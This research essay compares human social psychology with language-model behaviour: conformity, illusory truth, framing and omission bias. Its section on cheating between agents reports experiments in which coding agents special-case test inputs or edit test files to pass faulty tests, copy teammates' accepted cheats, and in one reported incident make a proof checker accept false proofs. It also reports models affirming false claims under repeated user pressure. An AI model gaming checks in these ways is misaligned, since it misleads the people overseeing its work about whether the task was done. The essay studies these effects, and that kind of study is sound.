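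Using Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shift towards preferred words informational and the shift towards unwritten words closer to normative, since the model adopts an answer it had not given. They use the terms only as labels, and the second shift may not be normative. A model may never write a word in 100 attempts and still recognise it as a good answer when somebody suggests it. If a wish to fit in were moving the models, one would also expect a clear shift towards the distant words.

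The experiment also had no control in which the word appeared ten times in the prompt without being attributed to participants. Some of the 49 points may come from the repetition alone.

### The number of people in the majority

The average shift towards preferred words grew from 22 points with one participant to 49 with ten, but it changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou write that this contradicts the intuition that conformity should grow with the number of participants.

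The plateau in the models is consistent with Asch's results, though it may be counterintuitive. His participants' error rate levelled off after three opponents and was slightly lower with fifteen than with four. The paper presents the plateau as a surprise, but someone who had read Asch's article would have predicted it, so this is one of the cases where human psychology was a good guide to how an effect varies with conditions.

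The match is only approximate. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test three or four participants, so nobody can tell whether the models levelled off at the same point as people. One participant produced 45% of the models' full shift, whereas one opponent in Asch's experiment produced about a tenth of the full shift in people. Some of the plateau may also be a ceiling effect, because a model that already chooses the group's word almost every time cannot move much further.

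It is also somewhat unclear which human result to use for comparison. *Majority rules* reviews experiments in which people judge harder material and answer privately after seeing what others have supposedly chosen. There, people become more likely to adopt an answer as more people support it. One possible reason is that the embarrassment of standing alone hardly increases after the third opponent, while each additional opinion still adds a little evidence. A model answering in a fresh chat has no audience, so its situation is arguably closer to the private experiments than to Asch's classroom. On that comparison, the plateau counts against the human prediction. A theory that can be matched to either result after the fact hasn't predicted much, so testers need to decide beforehand which human setting theirs resembles.

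### Evidence for normative influence

Bito and colleagues designed their experiment to detect normative influence specifically. They told a model that it was one of 20 people at a meeting who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several others at the meeting preferred the other fruit. There was no right answer, so the others' opinions gave the model little useful information.

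The two versions in the main comparison differed in one sentence, which said either that everybody would see how the model voted or that the ballot was secret. Other versions added whether the vote would count in a performance review, or whether the model would go on working with the same people. Public voting, being evaluated and continuing to work with the same group all increase normative influence in people.

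Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but conformed more when the vote would affect its review or when the working relationship would continue. Llama 3.1 8B didn't conform in any version. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time in the public ballot, so a continuing relationship couldn't increase its conformity further. In most of the models, conformity increased under the circumstances that theories of human conformity predict.

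Hu and Qu's result about repetition can't explain the difference between Bito and colleagues' two ballots, because both contained the same people giving the same opinions the same number of times. Most of a model's tendency to follow a majority could still come from the repeated answer, with the setting adding to it. Deutsch and Gerard found a similar division in people, where most of the errors persisted behind the partitions and the social setting changed the rest.

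It is harder to tell how the sentence about the ballot affected the model. A model given a prompt about named votes and performance reviews may continue it like a typical story about office politics. In earlier tests, Bose found that one model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, which looked like role-play. Bito and colleagues didn't name an experiment, but they assigned the model a name, a preference and a place at the table, so it could only respond by playing a role. The vote was also trivial. Somebody who slightly preferred apples might reasonably vote for bananas to please 19 colleagues, so conforming here isn't clearly a fault.

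Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times, but this is also weaker evidence than it appears. They set three of the models to choose their words without any randomness and two others to use very little, so repeating an identical prompt mostly produces the same answer. The 120 runs are therefore little evidence of what would happen with another sentence about the ballot, or with a decision about something other than fruit. As the tests of wording and chance showed, a fair comparison needs several phrasings of each version. It would also help to add a control sentence about something on the ballot that has nothing to do with being seen, such as the colour of the paper.

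Bito and colleagues looked for further evidence inside Llama 3.1 70B, where each layer produces a long list of numbers as the model processes a prompt. They recorded how these numbers changed when the ballot became public, and how they changed when the prompt said that the other people had inspected the room. They intended the second change to represent informational influence. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, and the researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have separate mechanisms, as they do in the human brain.

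That conclusion is too strong, because a sentence about ballots and one about wall colours would change a model's internal numbers differently even if neither affected its vote. To show separate mechanisms, the researchers would have to compare many public settings with many informative ones, then check that altering the numbers in each direction changes the model's vote.

Asch's variation in which a dissenter gave a worse answer than the majority suggests another test. If conformity depends on how many times an answer appears in the prompt, changing one of six identical wrong answers to a different wrong answer should reduce conformity only slightly. If unanimity affects models as it does people, the same change should reduce conformity sharply.

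Bito and colleagues also tried making one speaker more influential by adding to the prompt a record of earlier meetings where others had supported that speaker. Four models became more likely to agree with the speaker. The influence sometimes seemed to spread to a different speaker who wore a shirt of the same colour. Three models followed that second speaker more often, one did so less often, and two never conformed. This resembles a sociological theory of how irrelevant attributes can become signs of status, but the resemblance could easily be accidental because it appeared in only three of six models on one scenario.

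### Repetition by one person

If a repeated answer can sway a model without a crowd, a single user might sway it by repeating a claim. Psychologists have studied the effect of repetition on belief in people since 1977, when Hasher and colleagues had participants rate trivia statements over several sessions. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts that participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

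*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process and mistake that ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Language models have a rough counterpart to fluency, since they can predict a sentence more easily once it has appeared in a conversation, but this doesn't show that they become more likely to call the sentence true.

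Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models by Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. The share of replies that affirmed the false statement ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood.

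GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements when they first appeared and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. That looks like an illusory truth effect, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations. The user's insistence may have made the model more likely to agree, or its answers may have become less reliable as the conversation grew longer. A conversation of the same length in which the user made the claim once and then talked about something else would help distinguish these explanations.

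In some conversations GPT-3.5 alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Even if each repetition made the claim seem a little truer, the model would not necessarily switch to acceptance once and stay there, because its replies are partly random. Once acceptance and rejection had become about equally likely, it would switch back and forth by chance. Such switching is also easier to see in fifty separate replies than in a single truth rating from a human participant.

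The study found more errors on obscure topics. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. People also seem to rely on repetition more when they lack relevant knowledge, according to research cited in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*. The conditions match, but this is a fairly undemanding test, because almost any theory would predict more mistakes about things a model knows less well.

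The models could usually correct their mistakes in a new conversation. When the researchers submitted a model's own mistaken replies to it, four of the seven corrected all of them, according to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four mistakes in 5,000 replies. The researchers also tried 33 increasingly hostile prompts, ending with insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it often answered sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably tell what it meant. All seven models are now old, and most were already very resistant to this kind of repetition.

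*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) followed the human experiments more closely. Models read simulated social media feeds in which some statements appeared repeatedly, then rated those statements and new ones for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The last three ratings matter because people also tend to like things more after seeing them several times, an effect known as mere exposure. If repetition raises all four ratings equally, it has not specifically made the statement seem truer.

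Repetition affected the four models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, it raised truth ratings specifically, as the illusory truth effect predicts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised all the ratings, which looks like the mere exposure effect. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but scored them lower on other qualities, a combination that neither effect explains. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not change, and it was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Whether the illusory truth effect seems to carry over from humans to language models therefore depends on which model is tested.

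## Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Following others can lead a model to answer a question wrong in a conformity test, and it may also lead an agent to break a rule. Psychologists have studied copied misconduct in people since at least the 1960s and have theories about when seeing somebody break a rule leads an observer to do the same.

### Copied misconduct in people

In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura argues that people learn most of their behaviour by watching others. He distinguishes between learning an action and performing it. Somebody who watches a burglar pick a lock may learn how and never try it. Whether observers use what they have learned depends partly on what they saw happen to the person they watched.

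The text *Albert Bandura*, from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes a 1965 experiment in which children watched an adult attack a large doll and then be rewarded, be punished or face no consequences. The children who saw the punishment copied the attack less than the other two groups. The experimenters then offered all the children stickers and juice for every attack they could reproduce, and the three groups did equally well. Seeing the punishment had discouraged the children from copying the attack, but had not kept them from learning it.

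Seeing someone punished can have a large effect on behaviour. In one study that Bandura cites, children watched a film of someone breaking a rule about toys. Later, 80% of the children handled toys they had been told not to touch if the person in the film had seemed pleased with herself, compared with 20% if she had criticised herself. The average effect across studies is smaller. In *Effects of Vicarious Punishment*, Malouff, Thorsteinsson and colleagues (2009) combined 21 samples totalling 876 people and found that seeing someone punished reduced copying by 0.58 standard deviations. If half of the observers would otherwise have copied the behaviour, this effect would reduce the share to a little over a quarter.

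Bandura adds that seeing someone go unpunished for an action people normally disapprove of encourages copying as much as seeing them rewarded for it. Even seeing someone punished may encourage some copying. In a 1964 study by Walters and Parke, children who had watched a film of a rule-breaker being punished still broke the rule more readily than children who had watched no film.

The spread of cheating may also depend on who cheats. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, paid 141 Carnegie Mellon University students 50 cents for each number puzzle they solved. Nobody could finish all 20 puzzles in the five minutes allowed. Some students shredded their worksheets and reported their own scores, so they could cheat without being caught. In two versions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with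 the full $10. He wore a plain T-shirt in one version and a T-shirt from the nearby University of Pittsburgh in the other.

Students cheated more than usual when the actor seemed to be a fellow student, and less than usual when he seemed to come from Pittsburgh. Of those who saw the apparent fellow student cheat, 24.3% also claimed a perfect score, compared with 3.6% of those who saw the outsider. Both groups had learned that cheating was easy and safe, so the risk of getting caught can't explain the difference. Gino and colleagues attribute it to social norms, because people take their own group's behaviour as a guide and distance themselves from an outsider's.

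These numbers should be treated with caution. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure, according to Ethier (2026), *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*. Gino denies the allegations and is fighting the decision in court. The case concerns other papers, but nobody can check this one. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #135*, a page about where the paper's data came from, both of Gino's co-authors say they never had the raw data. Ayal writes that Gino took part in collecting it, and also lists later studies by other researchers with similar results.

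The finance industry provides independent evidence that misconduct spreads. Marketplace's *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (2018) reports on a study co-written by Will Gerken of the University of Kentucky. The study found that people became about 40% more likely to commit misconduct after a colleague with a record of it joined them.

### Seventeen experiments on agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid tested whether cheating also spreads between AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating on the task the check is supposed to measure. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions before starting it. An agent is one working session of a model, and an agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.

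Each agent got a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests. Suppose a program should multiply two numbers, but a test lists 54 as the answer to 7 × 8. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by writing one that returns 54 for those two numbers and multiplies correctly otherwise. The instructions banned such special cases, as well as changing or bypassing the tests, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

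Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by singling out test inputs, adjusting a value against the rules or editing the test file. A program flagged suspicious code, which language models then checked without knowing what the agent had seen. In the last of the 17 experiments, Vaid simply counted the submissions that passed the faulty test.

The agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, each entry was labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. In one early experiment, the record contained the teammates' real submissions. In several later ones, Vaid planted code from an agent that had actually cheated and changed one feature of the record at a time, such as the label. Agents in different versions faced the same problems, so the planted record could explain a difference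 in their behavior.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |

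The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them may mean little. But agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, and nearly all cheated after seeing cheating accepted. Theories of copied misconduct correctly predicted the existence and direction of this effect.

They gave no reason to expect it to be this large. Even among the students who saw an apparent classmate cheat, only about a quarter claimed a perfect score. But the tasks differed, which could explain part of the gap. A student could cheat a little, or earn some money honestly, while an agent had no honest way to pass every test.

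Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw only its neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater and the agents' own behaviour determined who was exposed after that. The experiment involved 2,292 agents over four rounds, enough for only about nine networks. No agent cheated on the second problem the networks worked on, so the spread also depended on the task.

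It is also unclear how widely the results apply. All the agents in the first 14 experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents overall, ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Four of the other five models also came from OpenAI. The only one from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

### Why rejection did not stop the copying

Most agents copied a planted cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". If agents learned from punished examples as people do, the label should have discouraged them. This looks like the clearest mismatch with the human theory, since a tester who relied on that theory would expect catching and rejecting cheats to stop them from spreading.

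The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because "rejected" was a poor equivalent of punishment. Correct code failed the faulty test, so an honest agent's work would be rejected too. Observers in the human experiments could avoid punishment by behaving well, but an agent that saw a rejected cheat had no reason to think that honest code would do better. The agent could also run the tests, find that the cheat passed and conclude that the label was wrong.

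Two other experiments came closer to real punishment. In one, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it, so a rejection was a judgement about the code. Of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat, 34% cheated. That is far below the 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid's abstract says rejection offers "little protection". It is about the same as the 33% among agents that saw an empty record, but those two groups had different instructions and may not be comparable.

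In the other experiment, the record showed an accepted cheat followed by a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Converted roughly to the scale that Malouff and colleagues used, the fall is about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice the human average of 0.58. A 68% rate is still alarming when the record shows a penalty, and a developer would be right to call the safeguard a failure. The rate stayed high because even a strong deterrent leaves many cheaters when nearly everyone would otherwise copy the example.

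Bandura's theory therefore predicted the direction of punishment's effect, but not how many agents would still cheat afterwards. The audit result is not evidence that agents respond to punishment less than people do.

Warnings from honest agents in the team chat had a similar limit. They reduced cheating when the record had no labels, but largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. Gino and colleagues also found that cheating fell when an actor asked aloud whether it was all right to cheat and the experimenter replied that students could do whatever they wanted. They think the question drew students' attention to their own standards of honesty. Vaid's warnings also told agents that the method was wrong, and that information alone may have reduced cheating.

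### A new method or a sign that cheating is allowed

A simpler explanation is that the teammate's code showed the agent a trick it had not thought of. An agent stuck on a test that correct code can't pass would then use the trick because it works. This explanation doesn't require norms, group membership or fear of punishment.

This would explain why a rejected cheat still spread, since the code works however it is labeled. It would also explain why agents cheated again on a new problem, where they could apply the same idea. But the new problem came later in the same conversation, and most of the agents that had seen a cheat had presumably just used one. They may have been repeating their own earlier behavior, as models seem to do after complying with a first request.

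Several of Vaid's experiments are relevant to this explanation. Experiments 1 and 4 removed the teammate by showing the cheat as code with no author or as the agent's own earlier attempt. Experiment 17 kept the accepted code but changed the information around it, for example by saying that the project lead had accepted it or that the record was for information only. Experiments 3 and 9 are especially useful because every agent saw the same cheating code and only the verdict on it changed. If the code mattered only as a source of ideas, the verdict should have made no difference. In Experiment 9, the audit line lowered cheating by 28 percentage points, so at least that much of the copying depended on something besides knowing the method.

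The agents that cheated with an empty record are further evidence. They had no example to copy and worked out a cheat themselves after reading that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. So the method was not hard to find for at least a third of the agents. They may have inferred from what they read that passing the tests mattered more than the written rules, and an "accepted" label on a teammate's cheat would be a stronger sign of this. Walters and Parke similarly proposed that children learn what is permitted by seeing what happens to someone who breaks a rule.

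The most likely explanation is that the example supplied both a method and a sign that the system would accept it. This fits well with Bandura's distinction between learning and performance, which separates knowing how to do something from having a reason to do it. The children who had seen an adult punished for an attack still copied it once they could earn juice and stickers. Training may have given agents a similarly strong incentive to pass tests, which would explain why so many used a method they had seen rejected. But this explanation was made after the fact. Bandura's theory doesn't specify how strong an incentive must be to outweigh a punishment, so it would fit a much lower rate of cheating equally well.

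Vaid's experiments can't test Gino and colleagues' explanation, because all the cheaters were teammates. A new experiment could test it by presenting the same accepted cheat as a rival team's work. If agents respond to group membership as the students apparently did, seeing the rival's cheat should reduce cheating. If they are only looking for a method that passes, the rival's cheat should spread about as well as a teammate's.

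Cheating has also spread between agents without an experimenter planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted results. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs, and the platform automatically added them to the library. Other agents found these proofs while looking for good techniques, which is how cheating would spread if agents mainly copied methods.

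Such incidents make it hard to tell whether agents cheated because other agents influenced them or because they were already inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case involving a shared message board and notes that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the agents did not choose what the records contained.

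Vaid suggests that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that future research check whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. Deletion keeps the cheat from agents that have not yet seen it, whereas leaving it in the record with a label can only discourage them from using it.

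## Gain, loss and yes-or-no wording

A framing experiment changes the wording but not the facts, so a model that considered only the facts would give the same answer each time. By contrast, an agent that reads that a teammate's cheat was accepted has learned something new about its situation.

### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease threatened 600 lives and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

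| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

The two wordings describe equal outcomes. If 200 of 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the safe programme is the same in both rows, and so is the risky one. The programmes also save the same number of people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200. But 72% of participants chose the safe programme with the gain wording and only 22% with the loss wording, as Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*

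Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. "200 people are saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains. "400 people die" sets it at no deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an outcome feels as good or bad as the square root of the number of lives:

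gain wording: safe = √200 ≈ 14.1, risky = 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2

loss wording: safe = −√400 = −20, risky = 2/3 × −√600 ≈ −16.3

The safe programme has the higher value under the gain wording, and the gamble has the higher value under the loss wording. The theory therefore predicts caution over gains and risk-taking over losses.

A rival explanation is that the effect comes from how people interpret the numbers. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites research by Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared after allowing for this. Someone who reads "200 people are saved" may take it to mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme better than an exact reading suggests. This explanation would apply to a language model more easily than prospect theory, because it requires only a grasp of ordinary usage and no feelings about loss.

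### Six models and the mirrored scenarios

For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Aadithya Chandramouli and Jeremy Gernand collected 11,519 choices in November 2026 from six models that answered without a reasoning step. In each of four scenarios, a safe option saved one third of what was at stake for certain, and a risky option saved either all of it or none. The scenarios concerned 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of equipment in the path of a storm, and 600 hectares of forest near a wildfire. Two scenarios gave the exact chance that the risky option would succeed (1 in 3), and the other two gave only a range (10% to 50%).

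The original scenarios described the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. A model that was more careful with people and money than with equipment and trees would therefore have seemed to react to the wording. To prevent this, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the same facts and the opposite wording.

They also varied how many of seven cards about the two options a model could open before choosing. The limit was 0, 2, 3 or 4, and the cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how far the share of safe choices fell, in percentage points, when the wording changed from gains to losses.

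| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the direction that prospect theory predicts. The shifts ranged from 27 to 79 points, compared with 50 points in the 1981 experiment. Every model shifted by at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored halves of the test, so a preference for certain topics can't explain the effect. Memory of the disease problem can't explain the larger shifts by itself, because the outbreak was only one of four topics and could account for at most 25 points.

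Opening two cards narrowed the gap in every model, but with further cards the gap grew again in Qwen3, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without any cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided that a gap under 10 points would matter little in practice. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit were clearly below that threshold.

The narrowing is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge. Models with cards answered in two steps instead of one, so the format of the conversation changed along with the information. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble. That would raise the share of safe choices with loss wording even if the model was still just as sensitive to the wording, while the share with gain wording was already close to 100%. The cards also described the outcomes as both gains and losses, which may have weakened the frame by itself. None of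 this explains why GPT-4o-mini, with loss wording, chose the safe option in 60% of runs with two cards but only 34% with four, even though it had read more arguments for that option.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. The outbreak scenario is the closest to the textbook example, so the models may have been continuing a familiar pattern. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths. Without cards, paraphrasing a scenario while keeping the same numbers and frame changed one model's gap by as much as 50 points.

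Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened no cards or one, 69% of their decisions were safe with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. Decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear difference. This resembles the narrowing in the models, but it doesn't show that reading reduced the effect, because the students chose how many cards to open and opened fewer in the loss-worded scenarios, which always came last. They also didn't see the mirrored versions, so the 19-point difference mixes the effects of wording, topic and order and can't be used as a human baseline for the size of the models' gaps.

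### Advice and voting

Psychologists distinguish risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, from attribute framing, which describes one feature of a single option favourably or unfavourably. People tend to think better of an operation when told that 80% of patients survive than when told that 20% die. In attribute framing, unfavourable wording makes an option less attractive, but in the disease problem it makes the gamble more attractive. A tester has to know which kind of framing a prompt contains before using human research to predict the direction of the effect.

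In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for high-stakes advice about health, finance, careers or legal rights, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment or an investment. The gain version of a scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the loss version gave the matching 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

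The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) switched between "yes" and "no", and 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 comparisons, was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording thus made the advice more cautious, as human research on attribute framing predicts. Someone who had read only about the disease problem would expect the opposite, but these prompts were closer to attribute framing because each described the prospects of a single action.

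GPT-4o-mini was again the most sensitive model, changing its answer in 63.3% of comparisons, while the other six ranged from 21.6% to 33.4%. Three people who did not know which wording a model had received rated a sample of the replies, and they found that replies to the loss wording presented more risk and were more strongly worded in favor of a particular course of action. In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that answers differed much more often between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording, so chance doesn't explain the effect. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, which suggests that most of the effect came from how the prompt expressed the numbers.

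The largest shift in any of these studies came from a voting game that Wang and Zhang (2026) gave to 82 models from 11 families in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. Anyone who votes for A survives, but those who vote for B survive only if B gets enough votes. One prompt emphasised the voter's own survival, and the other pointed out that everyone survives if more than half choose B. From the first prompt to the second, the share of B votes rose by 64.5 points, from 4.3% to 68.8%. It rose from 0% to 100% in the three Mistral models, but by only 10 points in the three DeepSeek models.

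Prospect theory hardly applies to this result, because neither prompt contrasts a gain with an equivalent loss. The different answers may even be reasonable, because the usefulness of a vote for B depends on how everybody else votes, and a voter who has just read that B can save everyone has some reason to think other readers will choose it. Wang and Zhang also used only one wording of each prompt and did not test people, so the 64.5-point difference shows that wording can matter a great deal, but not whether models resemble humans.

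### Why other tests find no effect or a reversed one

Imperatrice and colleagues found that the size and direction of one model's framing effect depended on how they measured it and on the details of the scenario. They tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each of a set of answers and picks the most likely one, rather than writing text. On a version of the original framing problem, Jev chose the safe option in 100% of runs with gain wording and 97% with loss wording, so its choices showed almost no framing effect. But the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average. The reported confidence scores imply a rise from roughly 5% to roughly 40%, which was seldom enough to make the risky option the more likely one. When they edited the scenario, Jev always chose the safe option, and loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about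 11 points.

A test that records only choices can therefore miss a strong effect in a model that leans heavily towards one answer. The direction of the effect can also depend on the scenario, so a test with few scenarios may find the human effect, its reverse or no effect.

Payne's experiments support the same conclusion. He gave five models new scenarios, each with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option of equal average value. In a sports final, the models chose the riskiest tactic in 85.6% of runs when their team was behind and 0.8% when the score was level. In a scenario about changing careers, all five models took fewer risks with loss wording, and in one about a business merger the wording made little difference. The effect disappeared when Payne removed the story and left only the mathematics. The sports result is the weakest evidence of framing, because a team 15 points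 behind with two minutes left has nothing to gain from playing safe, so its situation differs from that of a level team, not just the description.

The effect of wording also depends on the kind of model. In one model, Bose found a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment, and Ge and colleagues found that wording hardly affected reasoning models.

Kraishan got the reverse result, with his models averaging −0.34 on framing questions from the same benchmark that had given Malberg and colleagues an average of 0.41. He mentions several differences that could explain this: he used newer models, asked only five questions, and averaged ten answers where Malberg and colleagues had used single ones.

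Another possible reason is the scoring. Both studies multiply the shift in a model's answer by k (1 or −1), but their published formulas subtract in opposite orders:

Malberg: k × (control answer − biased answer) / larger of the two answers

Kraishan: k × (biased answer − control answer) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose k is 1 and an unfavourable wording lowers a model's answer from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. Malberg's formula gives 2/5 = 0.40, and Kraishan's gives −2/6 = −0.33. The same behaviour would count as human-like in one study and reversed in the other, and these scores are close to the two studies' averages. Kraishan writes that he applied the benchmark's k as specified so that positive scores would match the human direction. If he reversed the sign of k to fit his formula, there is no problem, but he doesn't mention doing so. His human-like result for anchoring doesn't show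 whether he did, because the benchmark's full formula can score an answer by its distance from a reference value and so may use k differently there. Kraishan has released his data, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the reversal is too uncertain to count as a failure of the human theory.

The questions may also be unsuited to testing prospect theory. Models answer them on a scale of 7 or 11 points, which suits rating one option better than choosing between a safe outcome and a gamble. The human research that Malberg and colleagues cite includes studies of how managers judge performance figures and how shoppers react to product descriptions. If the framing questions follow those studies, they test attribute framing, and a positive or negative score would not show whether a model gambles to avoid losses.

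### Doing nothing and saying no

The wording of a moral question also determines whether "yes" means acting or holding back. Many people judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether models share this bias. Their first study compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people.

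*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants. Both groups faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 situations in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group situations. In the moral dilemmas, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so a general respect for rules can't explain the preference. A tester relying on human psychology would have correctly predicted this omission bias and its direction, but would have underestimated its size.

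The second study, with 474 people, found a tendency that was not in the human data. Most models leaned towards answering "no", whatever "no" meant. An invented example shows how this differs from omission bias:

| Question | With omission bias | With a bias towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report my colleague? | No | No |
| Should I keep quiet about my colleague? | Yes | No |

A model with omission bias advises the user to keep quiet in both conversations, while a model with a bias towards "no" advises the user to keep quiet in one and to speak up in the other. Anyone who asked only the first question could not tell the two apart. Changes of wording affected people's answers somewhat, but much less than the models'. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, again found both biases in models.

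Not every model leaned towards "no". Cheung and colleagues reported GPT-4o as an exception in an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two models answered when asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, while the reasoning model o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time.

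To find out where the biases come from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version post-trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the base model and CENTAUR, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, did not. This is evidence against the idea that models pick up omission bias from human writing, since the base model had learned from the same text. More likely, post-training rewarded cautious answers, which often look like advice to do nothing. The chatbot would then resemble people partly by coincidence, because its bias would have a different cause. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and a base model that often answers at random could seem unbiased because its errors cancel out.

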